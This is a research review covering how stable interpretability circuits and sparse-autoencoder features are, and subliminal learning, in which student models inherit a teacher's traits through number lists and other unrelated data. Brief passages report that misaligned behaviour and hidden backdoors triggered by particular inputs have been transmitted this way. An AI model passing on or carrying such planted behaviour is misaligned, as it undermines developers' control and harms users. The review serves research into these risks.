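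The search method may also account for part of the contrast. At the same circuit size, a common variant of EAP recovered only 2 to 15% of the accuracy of the larger Pythia models on the copying task, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99%. Mahale's scoring methods and those in the variance study came largely from the EAP family. Results may differ for GPT-2 small and its task, but the comparison suggests that some of the reported instability comes from the search methods.

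Makou and colleagues also warn that many studies test a circuit while keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including edges that the search had discarded. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit may pass such a test because of edges that are not in it.

### One label for several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to merge different mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao did this on purpose, using a set of prompts that was half addition and half entity binding, where the model must recall which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition alone scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit for entity binding alone scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixed prompts scored well on both, with 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

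The circuit combined two mechanisms, which was evident from its edges but not from its high faithfulness. Of the edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit, 28% from both, and 2% from neither.

The same problem can go unnoticed within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or type of content. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on the other.

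| Result for the pair | Number of pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one of the circuits does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

Pairs that transfer in one direction are ambiguous, since one mechanism may include the other. The best evidence of separate mechanisms comes from the pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, but there are only seven. The overlap in the last column was practically the same for pairs that transferred fully and pairs that transferred one way, so it provides little evidence about whether two circuits share a mechanism.

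Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for a circuit. They compute edge scores for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and extract a circuit from each cluster. These circuits showed different patterns of faithfulness, but the researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses to test. This caution seems right, since scores for single prompts are noisy and a clustering algorithm will find groups even in noise.

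### Circuits with a guarantee

Voting is another way to deal with unstable edges. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a search 1,000 times, each time on a random part of the examples. They keep a component only if they are confident that it would appear in more than a set share of such runs, typically 95%. Statistical theory then guarantees that the selected components would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of examples. That number is one for their main image experiments and reaches 59 for some language tasks with more examples.

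Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 seeds on 100 classes of images, and the resulting circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973. But the seeds only determined which examples each run left out, and the image model and the full set of examples stayed the same. They describe the method as stable by construction, because it drops any component on which the runs disagree.

Stability also does not prove that a circuit explains the model. The circuits for standard images kept about a third of the network's channels and classified 95% of the images correctly, compared with 78% for the full network. On a set of difficult images, the circuits scored 94% and the network 7%. A circuit that correctly classifies images the network gets wrong does not reproduce the network's behaviour. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a strong bias towards answering "crocodile" would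 raise a crocodile circuit's score.

The results for GPT-2 small are easier to interpret because the circuits matched the model's perfect accuracy on three tasks. They contained 12.9% of the edges for indirect object identification and 1.0% for the task with years, compared with 30% and 4% without the voting. Much of a circuit found without voting can therefore consist of edges that the behaviour doesn't need, which makes the mechanism look more spread out than it is.

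### Features that disappear and subspaces that return

So far the parts of a circuit have been heads, MLPs and neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

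Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is how strongly the feature is present (zero for nearly all features at any one time), and $b$ is a constant. Ideally the list would contain the units the model itself computes with.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only their starting weights. They then paired the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible. A feature counted as shared if matching by the directions that detect it and matching by the directions that write it gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. A smaller pair trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%.

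Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One feature with no counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. The amount of sharing was higher for an older type of autoencoder and lower for larger autoencoders.

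Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity.

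Together, however, the unstable features filled a region of the activation space, a subspace, that was much the same for every seed. Similarly, one person may describe every location in a city by its distance north and east, and another by its distances along two diagonal avenues. The two pairs of directions are different, but they cover the same map.

To test whether this could produce the observed pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time. They also found the plane, but the features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this shows how instability can arise but does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

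More data helps only up to a point. About 8% of features in the GPT-2 experiment were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million. But in one case only 2% of their features closely matched features of the 500-million-token autoencoder, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features will eventually agree under certain conditions, one of which is that all the best solutions have the same features. That condition fails where a plane can have many equally good sets of axes.

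This matters when someone counts features to decide whether a behaviour is diffuse. A behaviour that depends on a single direction in a shared subspace could need one feature from one autoencoder and a dozen from another. Readable feature descriptions don't rule out this problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most features were unstable, but automatically generated descriptions could still score well.

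### Telling a diffuse mechanism from a noisy method

A circuit could be large or changeable for at least three reasons, and the experiments above suggest how to tell them apart. The comparison should be limited to circuits that reproduce the behaviour when only their own edges are active, because otherwise it would mostly involve circuits that fail to do so.

Grouping the prompts is essential because averaging over them can make compact mechanisms look diffuse. Suppose a task covers 20 equally common kinds of question, and the model answers each kind with its own ten edges. In the average over all prompts, each of these 200 edges has a twentieth of the importance it has for its own kind of question. No small set of edges stands out, and the pooled circuit is 20 times as large as any of the mechanisms in it.

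| Test | Noisy method | Several tasks under one label | Diffuse mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the edges that most searches agree on | A small core does nearly all the work | The core is large, or fails on some prompts | A small core does little |
| Try each circuit on the other circuits' prompts | They work | Some fail, in both directions | Large circuits work, small ones fail everywhere |
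| Group the prompts, then search each group | Little changes | Each group has a small circuit of its own | Every group still needs a large circuit |

Redundancy can complicate these results, since a compact mechanism may have a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for backups by removing the circuits it had found for the difference between living and non-living things, then running the same search on what was left. The search found no strong compact backup, which suggests that the circuits were not just one choice among many. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over a much larger set of edges.

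The last column of the table is the least certain. Makou and colleagues built networks with separate mechanisms and confirmed that their tests could detect them. None of these studies includes the matching control, which would be a network built so that its behaviour is diffuse. Without that control, a behaviour that fits the last column may still have a short mechanism when described in terms other than edges, such as a single direction in the residual stream.

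## How a trait passes between models through unrelated data

A language model that favours owls can pass this preference to another model through lists of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026. They called it subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires its teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to the trait. It seemed a good candidate for a diffuse behaviour because the signal had to lie in slight statistical biases that no reader would notice.

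### The number experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The teacher is an ordinary chat model with a system prompt, an instruction that comes before every conversation. The prompt tells it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. Researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, then filter out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student is a fresh copy of the same base model, without the owl prompt. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 of the remaining lists and then ask for its favourite animal in many different ways.

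Any fine-tuning might change a model's favourite animal, so the experiment needs a control. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) included one in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, which tested a preference for cats in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The original model chose the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference chose it in 2.9%, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats chose it in 91.1%.

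The effect is often weaker than this. Nief and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but that the only animal preferences that transferred in Qwen were for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. With other LoRA settings, Nief and colleagues also transferred preferences for eagles, owls and wolves, but not dolphins. Student models often lost the preference when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. In one setting, students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the original system prompt and in 12.9% without it.

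### Other traits and other data

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) lists prompting, fine-tuning and adding a vector to the model's activations as ways to give a teacher its trait. Researchers can also replace the teacher's own text with existing data, selected because a prompted teacher would favour it.

The traits go beyond favourite animals. Nief and colleagues obtained noisier results for trees and bands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, note that Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with the developers' intentions. Others have transmitted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

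Traits can also pass through data other than numbers. Cloud and colleagues also used computer code and chains of thought, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) adds paraphrases of ordinary text. The choice of data can greatly affect how often students show the trait. When Li, Ying and colleagues changed only the prompts that the cat-loving teacher answered, its students chose the cat in 90.8% of answers after training on numbers, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after medical questions. They suggest that random input activates more of the network and so exposes more of what changed in the teacher, but results from three kinds of data and one animal give this idea little support.

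Training a language model on numbers can change the pictures made by an image generator that uses it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model that also serves as an image generator's text encoder. They replaced the encoder with a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats, and left the rest of the generator unchanged. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of images with a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points. Students of teachers with a preference for a colour or an art style changed the images very little.

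### The gradient argument

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why imitation can transmit a trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) sets out the theorem's core in a few lines.

Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the outputs that the student will imitate. This is a table of how much each output changes when each weight increases slightly. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

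$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. This is usually a different direction from the teacher's, but it cannot point against it:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \Delta_T^\top J^\top J\, \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can be zero only if the teacher's training left all the imitated outputs unchanged.

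Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step, so that $\Delta_T$ is the direction in which the trait grows fastest. Any small move that points partly in this direction strengthens the trait. The student's move therefore strengthens it whenever the inner product is positive, and the calculation does not depend on what the imitated outputs are about.

### A model with two weights

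A model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, can show the effect. Let the strength of the trait be $b - 2a$ and the unrelated output be $a + b$. The trait grows fastest if $a$ falls by 2 for every 1 that $b$ rises, so training changes the teacher's weights by $(-2, 1)$. This raises the strength of the trait by 5 and changes the unrelated output by $-2 + 1 = -1$.

The student has access only to the unrelated output, which is 1 lower in the teacher. Both weights affect that output equally, so gradient descent lowers both by the same amount. A step of $(-1, -1)$ changes the student's trait by $-1 - 2(-1) = 1$. A step half as long would match the teacher's unrelated output and raise the trait by 0.5, a tenth of the teacher's gain.

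In another model, the unrelated output might still be $a + b$ while the trait is $b + 2a$. The same data again move the student along $(-1, -1)$, but its trait now falls by 3. The drop of 1 in the output carries no information about the trait by itself. Its effect on the trait depends on how each weight influences both quantities, which in a real network depends partly on the initialization.

A real network has billions of weights, and each contributes a term to the inner product. The argument gives a short reason why the sum of these terms is positive. It does not identify which weights matter or predict which numbers an owl-loving teacher will produce more often. It therefore addresses the training question but leaves the mechanism question unanswered.

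If accidental connections among the weights carry the signal, adding more of them should strengthen it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to every weight matrix of a model and using the same noisy model as both teacher and student. The trait transferred much better. They take this as strong evidence, though not proof, that noise in the original weights plays a key role.

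### Where real training breaks the assumptions

The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes thousands of steps. After the first one, the student is no longer at the shared starting point, and later steps could in principle undo the gain.

Kitkana and Arora checked this in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits from labelled images. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 seeds, students classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

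On 78% of the training steps, the direction that improved the imitation also improved digit recognition, but the two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. To test whether such a slight alignment could matter, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition. Accuracy dropped to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs about as well as before. For this network, the alignment therefore causes the transfer, through many steps that each contribute very little.

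Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the digit experiment and reached 75.2%, compared with 9.5% when the student had different starting weights. They split the effect of many training steps into three parts. The first has the same form as the effect in the one-step argument, so it cannot work against the trait. The other two come from changes in the Jacobian during training and from interference between training examples. Li, Ying and colleagues treat these two as noise that averages out, an assumption that fits their results but does not follow from the mathematics.

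In Zhang and Chen's experiments, students did better as teachers moved further from the shared starting point, because the signal grew. Beyond a certain distance, students did worse because the Jacobian at the starting point no longer described the teacher well.

A positive inner product can also be too small to matter. If the teacher in the two-weight model moved by $(-1, 1)$, its trait would rise by 3 while $a + b$ stayed the same, and the student would learn nothing. Zhang and Chen found something similar in networks that classify both digits and clothing. They trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then had students imitate only the teachers' outputs for digits. Narrow, fully connected students made the clothing mistake 41% as often as their teachers. Convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, passed on almost none of it.

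Language models fit the argument less well. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three open models when they used plain gradient descent, even though the students matched the number data about as well as students that did acquire the trait. Full fine-tuning failed too. The effect appeared reliably only with LoRA and an optimizer such as Adam. Another group has reported transfer with carefully tuned gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it. They think a few weights with very large gradients drown out the signal unless each weight has its own step size, as in Adam.

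None of this contradicts the theorem, which allows the effect to be tiny. But the theorem assumes plain gradient descent, and its guarantee doesn't hold for Adam. If an optimizer scaled the steps for $b$ three times as much as those for $a$, the student in the two-weight model would move along $(-1, -3)$ and its trait would fall by 1.

A more basic mismatch is that in most of the language-model experiments, the teacher gets its trait from a prompt, which changes no weights, so $\Delta_T$ is zero. The argument can apply only if some small change to the weights would have had nearly the same effect as the prompt. It therefore explains the digit networks well, but for chatbots it is closer to an analogy. Blank and colleagues propose a different account, in which the student learns a single direction in its activations.

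### Ten generations of students

Developers often train models on text from other models, so a trait could pass through a chain of them. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed an owl preference through three chains of Qwen2.5-7B models. They trained only the first model in each chain on text about owls, fine-tuning it on 90 question-and-answer pairs whose answers all named the owl. That model then continued 30,000 number lists. After filtering, the lists became the training data for a fresh copy of the base model. That copy produced the lists for the next one, and so on for ten generations.

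| Model | Answers that mention owls |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0% |
| First model, trained on owl text | 100% |
| Generation 1, trained on numbers | 55.6% |
| Generation 10, trained on numbers | 21.1% |

The rates for the chains pool 60 answers from each of the three chains, while the original model's rate is based on 300 answers. The first generation kept 55.6% of the original model's rate, and later generations kept about 90% per step. If every generation had kept only 55.6% of the previous one's rate, about 0.3% of the original rate would have remained after ten generations. The first step was unusual because it was the only one where the training data changed from owl text to numbers.

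Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's activations had shifted from the original model's in the direction that the owl-trained models had shifted. In one of the later layers, generation 10 still had 57.5% of the first model's shift. When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training, generation 10 never mentioned owls in 180 answers, yet the shift remained positive for every question. A positive shift does not guarantee a hidden preference, though. In a fourth chain, where the trait never reached the students' answers, the shift was still 15 to 18% of the first model's when the default prompt was present.

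That fourth chain failed because its first model put words into nearly all of its number lists, so the filter left little to train on. How often a model did this depended on chance. Vo and colleagues trained eight such models with different seeds, which changed the sample of owl examples and the starting LoRA weights. All eight named the owl every time, but the share of their lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers chose two of the three successful chains because their first models had high pass rates, so the slow decay may not be typical. Ten generations are also too few to show whether the preference disappears or levels off.

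Traits can also decay slowly when the training data display them openly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained chains of models on text showing one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. The traits mostly faded or held steady. When the models trained on documents, a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Traits grew reliably only under a different procedure, in which each model continued from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer the predecessor's answers to those of the original model. Nobody has yet tried this procedure with data that hide the trait.

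### Related traits

Most experiments test only whether the student acquires the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also looked at its neighbours. They took 30 traits of one kind, such as favourite colours, and trained a separate student for each. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, they averaged the following gain over ten questions:

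$$\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z')}{p_{\text{before}}(z')}$$

A 30 by 30 table shows how each teacher affects each answer. Such tables were made for 30 combinations of model, type of trait, type of data and training method. The five models included versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, and the data included numbers, chemical symbols, Python code and solutions to maths problems.

In 678 of the 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 of these, the answers that gained more included one from the same group, such as another shade of the same colour. For example, a teacher that loved emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The student of a teacher that loved vermilion was only about 1.2 times as likely as a control student to say "vermilion", but about 500 times as likely to say "scarlet" and about 54,000 times as likely to say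 "red". Such large ratios are possible because the original model chose blue 88.5% of the time and rarely named anything else.

After 43 training steps, the students had all changed in much the same way. Blue had lost probability under 29 of the 30 teachers, and most other colours had gained. An experimenter who tested only the teacher's own colour at that point could have mistaken this general shift for transmission. The changes began to differ by teacher later. With the vermilion teacher, the four reddish colours rose together at first, and then red and scarlet rose more than the other two.

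A student may also pick up a concept from its teacher without the teacher's attitude towards it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The attitude did seem to pass to students for crimson, which they named as their favourite colour in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if it hated it.

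A trait's meaning gives some indication of which related traits will also gain, even in a model with different weights. After Zhao and Zhong removed the general shifts, answers from the teacher's group gained more on average than answers from other groups in all 30 of their combinations. When they compared the patterns of transfer between groups across the five models, the typical correlation was 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals.

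## Whether the two models must share a starting point

Cloud and colleagues found that traits rarely passed between different base models. When they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, the hidden preference transferred at a rate close to zero, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Phantom Transfer*. Traits sometimes passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but not between model families.

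This suggested that the signal depended on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The gradient argument assumes shared weights, and in the two-weight example the same data had opposite effects on two models. On this view, training on a slight excess of certain numbers makes a model favour owls only if its network happens to have the right connections. A developer could then prevent a student from inheriting a teacher's traits simply by choosing a teacher from another model family.

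"The same starting point" can mean either the random weights before any training or the finished base model from which developers fine-tune both teacher and student. The gradient argument holds only if the two share a base model. Two models that began with the same random weights but trained on the same text in a different order already have different weights before fine-tuning.

The early experiments could not separate these possibilities, and neither can a more recent one. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 teacher with improved letter counting answered everyday instructions, and students trained on the answers. In one setup, a student built from the same Qwen model improved by 32.5 percentage points at counting letters, to 59.8%. A student built from Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised it to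 80.9%. But Qwen and Nemotron differ in starting weights, training text and architecture.

### Changing one difference at a time

Tang, Anand and Paulo varied these differences separately. They used base models, which continue text rather than answer questions, so they fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", all completed with the same animal. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers. They filtered these continuations and trained a student on 10,000 of them. They then measured the average probability that the student gave the animal as the next word in 50 new sentences. This measure can reveal changes far too small to alter the student's most likely answer.

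Most of the models were versions of Pythia-160M, including the replacements that the researchers trained after finding the fault in PolyPythias. To vary the training text, they used OLMo models with about a billion weights, whose developers had trained the same design on three different collections of web text. They also compared models of different sizes (Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M) and different architectures (Pythia and OLMo).

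Each student had a control trained with the same settings on numbers that the teacher's base model wrote before it had any special preference. For each pair of models, the researchers tried about ten teachers and 30 to 56 sets of student settings. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control for that pair did.

Some students will pass this test by luck. To find out how many, the researchers took each group of matched runs, labelled a random one as the control, and counted again. They repeated this 20,000 times. When initialization and data order both differed, 5,010 of 26,879 real students beat every control, while 95% of the random relabellings gave 586 or fewer. No relabelling matched the real count in any of the ten conditions.

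| Base models of teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
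| OLMo, same initialization, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initialization, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

So a shared starting point is not necessary in either sense, but it greatly affects how much of the trait transfers. The test checks whether transfer ever happens, and a thorough search over settings will find it even if it is rare. Someone who trained a single student on numbers from an unrelated Pythia model would probably see no transfer, because 81% of such students failed to beat the best control. The median of 0.8 points excludes those failures, so it overstates the typical result. Cloud and colleagues' near-zero scores are therefore compatible with these results.

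A gain of 0.8 points can still be large in relative terms. The untuned Pythia-160M models gave the chosen animals probabilities between 0.11% and 1.24%, so the least likely ones would become several times more likely. The gain was also specific to the teacher's animal. When dog preferences passed from other models into Pythia-160M, the probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 points on average in the students examined, and no other animal's probability rose by more than 0.1 points.

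The medians of 1.9 and 0.8 in these two rows do not show that a shared data order helps. Dogs transferred better than the other animals, and they account for about half of the successful students in the first row but only a fifth in the second. Among dogs alone, the second row has the higher median, at 5.6 points compared with 3.3. A matched comparison of average gains found no significant difference.

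The matched comparisons also show that most of the advantage of a shared starting point comes from sharing the trained base model, and much less from sharing its random initialization. For dogs, counting failures as well as successes, students from the teacher's own base model gained 45.4 points more than students from a Pythia model with a different initialization and data order. Sharing the initialization alone added only 6.8 points, and in OLMo it made no detectable difference.

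These results come from small models and simple preferences. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often required long training that also made students worse at predicting ordinary text. This was hardly a problem in OLMo.

The experiments also weaken the claim that language models need LoRA and an optimizer like Adam for the effect. With plain gradient descent, LoRA students of Pythia-160M acquired the trait at least as strongly as with AdamW, once the researchers had raised the learning rate several hundredfold. Full fine-tuning failed with AdamW at all eight learning rates they tried. It worked with plain gradient descent, but less well than LoRA. Full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent had failed for Blank and colleagues, but they do not state the learning rate they used.

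### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The advantage of a shared base model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than its text. In this form of distillation, the student writes its own continuation of a passage of ordinary text. The teacher then assigns probabilities to the next token at every position, and training reduces the divergence $D(p_{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}})$ between the two sets of predictions. Tang, Anand and Paulo excluded any continuation that mentioned an animal. Their control students learned from a teacher fine-tuned on documents without animals.

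The experiments covered all 100 ordered pairs of ten Pythia-160M models for bears and lions, and a smaller selection of pairs for four other animals. Every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, and students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. In further tests with bears, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of models that differed in size or family. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired a stronger preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. Two Pythia models acquired a preference about 30 points stronger from an OLMo teacher than from teachers built on their own base models.

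This is probably because the method can reveal the trait directly. No training text mentions bears, but at many positions the teacher gives the word "bear" a higher probability than usual, and the student learns to do the same. Learning this does not depend on accidental connections inside one network, because a probability for "bear" means the same thing for any model with that token in its vocabulary.

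Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this by training students only on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, with and without 43 tokens for animal names. Leaving out the animal names reduced transfer drastically. Some transfer survived when teacher and student had the same base model, but almost none survived from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. This fits the idea that the openly visible signal crosses easily between models and the rest depends on a shared base. The researchers could not rule out that the rest came from other tokens related to bears.

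### Good teachers and good students

Even with number lists, the match between teacher and student does not fully determine how much passes between them, because some models are better teachers or better students than others. In the experiments with probabilities, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Among the OLMo models, the one trained on the C4 dataset had the weakest transfer to its own copies but taught the other two comparatively well.

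Pythia's saved checkpoints make it possible to follow both abilities through training. Tang, Anand and Paulo fine-tuned teachers and students from different checkpoints of the same run and tried all the combinations. For number lists, transfer stayed weak for much of training and then rose sharply, at a time that varied between models. The early teachers named their animal almost every time, so they did not lack the preference. A simple product describes most of the results:

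$$M_{ts} \approx a_t \, b_s$$

Here $M_{ts}$ is the transfer from teacher checkpoint $t$ to student checkpoint $s$, $a_t$ measures how well $t$ teaches, and $b_s$ measures how well $s$ learns. With a correction for how close together the checkpoints are, the formula accounts for about 95 to 98% of the variation in thirteen grids of Pythia checkpoints.

The ability to teach a preference and the ability to learn one can develop at different times. Teachers from step 85,000 of Pythia-160M had more effect on students from later checkpoints than on students from the same step. The difference was starker when students learned from probabilities: in all 33 grids, teachers from step 2,000 passed the preference to late students, while late teachers passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000. The ability to teach appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to learn between steps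 2,000 and 4,000. The early teachers also had weaker preferences, so part of the pattern may reflect how the teachers acquired the trait.

Within a training run, a checkpoint that learns well from one teacher tends to learn well from the others. This counts against the idea that the numbers are a code that works for only one exact set of weights, since transfer should then be strongest between identical checkpoints. It is weaker evidence about unrelated models, because all the checkpoints in a grid share an initialization and much of their training.

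A failed transfer also does not show whether the teacher or the student caused the failure. In two of 72 comparisons between Pythia models, students built from a different base model eventually overtook students built from the teacher's base model, even though both groups trained on the same number lists.

### What the number lists contain

None of this identifies what it is in the lists that makes a student prefer dogs. One proposal is token entanglement, which Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) set out in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. Because a token's score is the dot product of its output embedding $u$ with the model's final vector, shifting that vector slightly towards "owl", by $\varepsilon u_{\text{owl}}$, changes the score of the token "087" by

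$$\varepsilon \, u_{\text{owl}} \cdot u_{087}$$

The dot product of two token embeddings is zero only if they are perpendicular. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but only thousands of dimensions, so its embeddings cannot all be perpendicular. Zur and colleagues suggest that a teacher that favours owls therefore writes "087" slightly more often. When the student learns to give "087" a higher probability, the probability of "owl" also rises.

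They tested part of this without training. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it preferred cats rose from 1% to 90%. This kind of prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on numbers had worked for 7. The two methods tended to succeed with the same animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more frequent in lists from a teacher that favoured that animal than in the other lists.

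The evidence that these numbers cause the transfer is less complete. Entangled tokens usually have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from using any token with a probability below 5%. Transfer of the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%. Unlikely tokens evidently contribute, but nearly half of the effect remained, and the test can't isolate the contribution of entangled tokens because the filter removes other unlikely tokens too.

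A reader raised a more serious objection in the forum discussion of *It's Owl in the Numbers*. Cloud and colleagues had shuffled the numbers in their training data, either within each answer or across all the answers, and this drastically reduced transfer. Shuffling does not change how often each number appears in the data, so it should not have reduced transfer if a surplus of "087" carries the preference. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo, Cloud and colleagues saw the reduction in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues saw it in Qwen and Gemma models when they shuffled across answers. Both groups concluded that the order and context of the numbers matter more than which numbers appear.

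Schrodi and colleagues' own explanation fits this better. As Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the influence comes from divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different biases would continue a sequence differently. Suppose owl and cat teachers would write nearly the same list, but after "654, 823" one would choose 571 and the other 298. Only that choice distinguishes them. Shuffling keeps the 571 but moves it to a position where it no longer indicates which teacher wrote the list.

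Feng and colleagues found that more unique lists increase transfer, while repeating a small set does not have the same effect. They point out in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* (Feng, 2026) that divergence tokens would account for this, because repeating 10,000 lists only repeats the same few informative positions. This does not explain why low-rank LoRA adapters need so much less data than high-rank ones.

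### Number frequencies alone

Tang, Anand and Paulo removed even more information than shuffling does, and in Pythia much of the effect remained. They recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's continuations. They then took lists from the untuned model and replaced each number in its continuations with a random draw from these frequencies, so the new numbers didn't depend on the prompt or on one another.

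For dogs in Pythia-160M, students gave the animal an average probability of 73.0% after training on the teacher's real lists, 45.9% after the synthetic ones, and 1.1% after ordinary ones. The synthetic lists therefore retained

$$\frac{45.9 - 1.1}{73.0 - 1.1} \approx 62\%$$

of the transfer. Across four animals and three Pythia models, the figure ranged from 40 to 92%. For elephants in four OLMo models, it was only 5 to 36%.

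Transfer depends on which numbers are used, as token entanglement would predict. When the researchers reassigned the same frequencies to different numbers of the same length, transfer fell close to the control level in five of six comparisons. A single number drawn from the teacher's frequencies also worked better alone than when nine ordinary numbers followed it.

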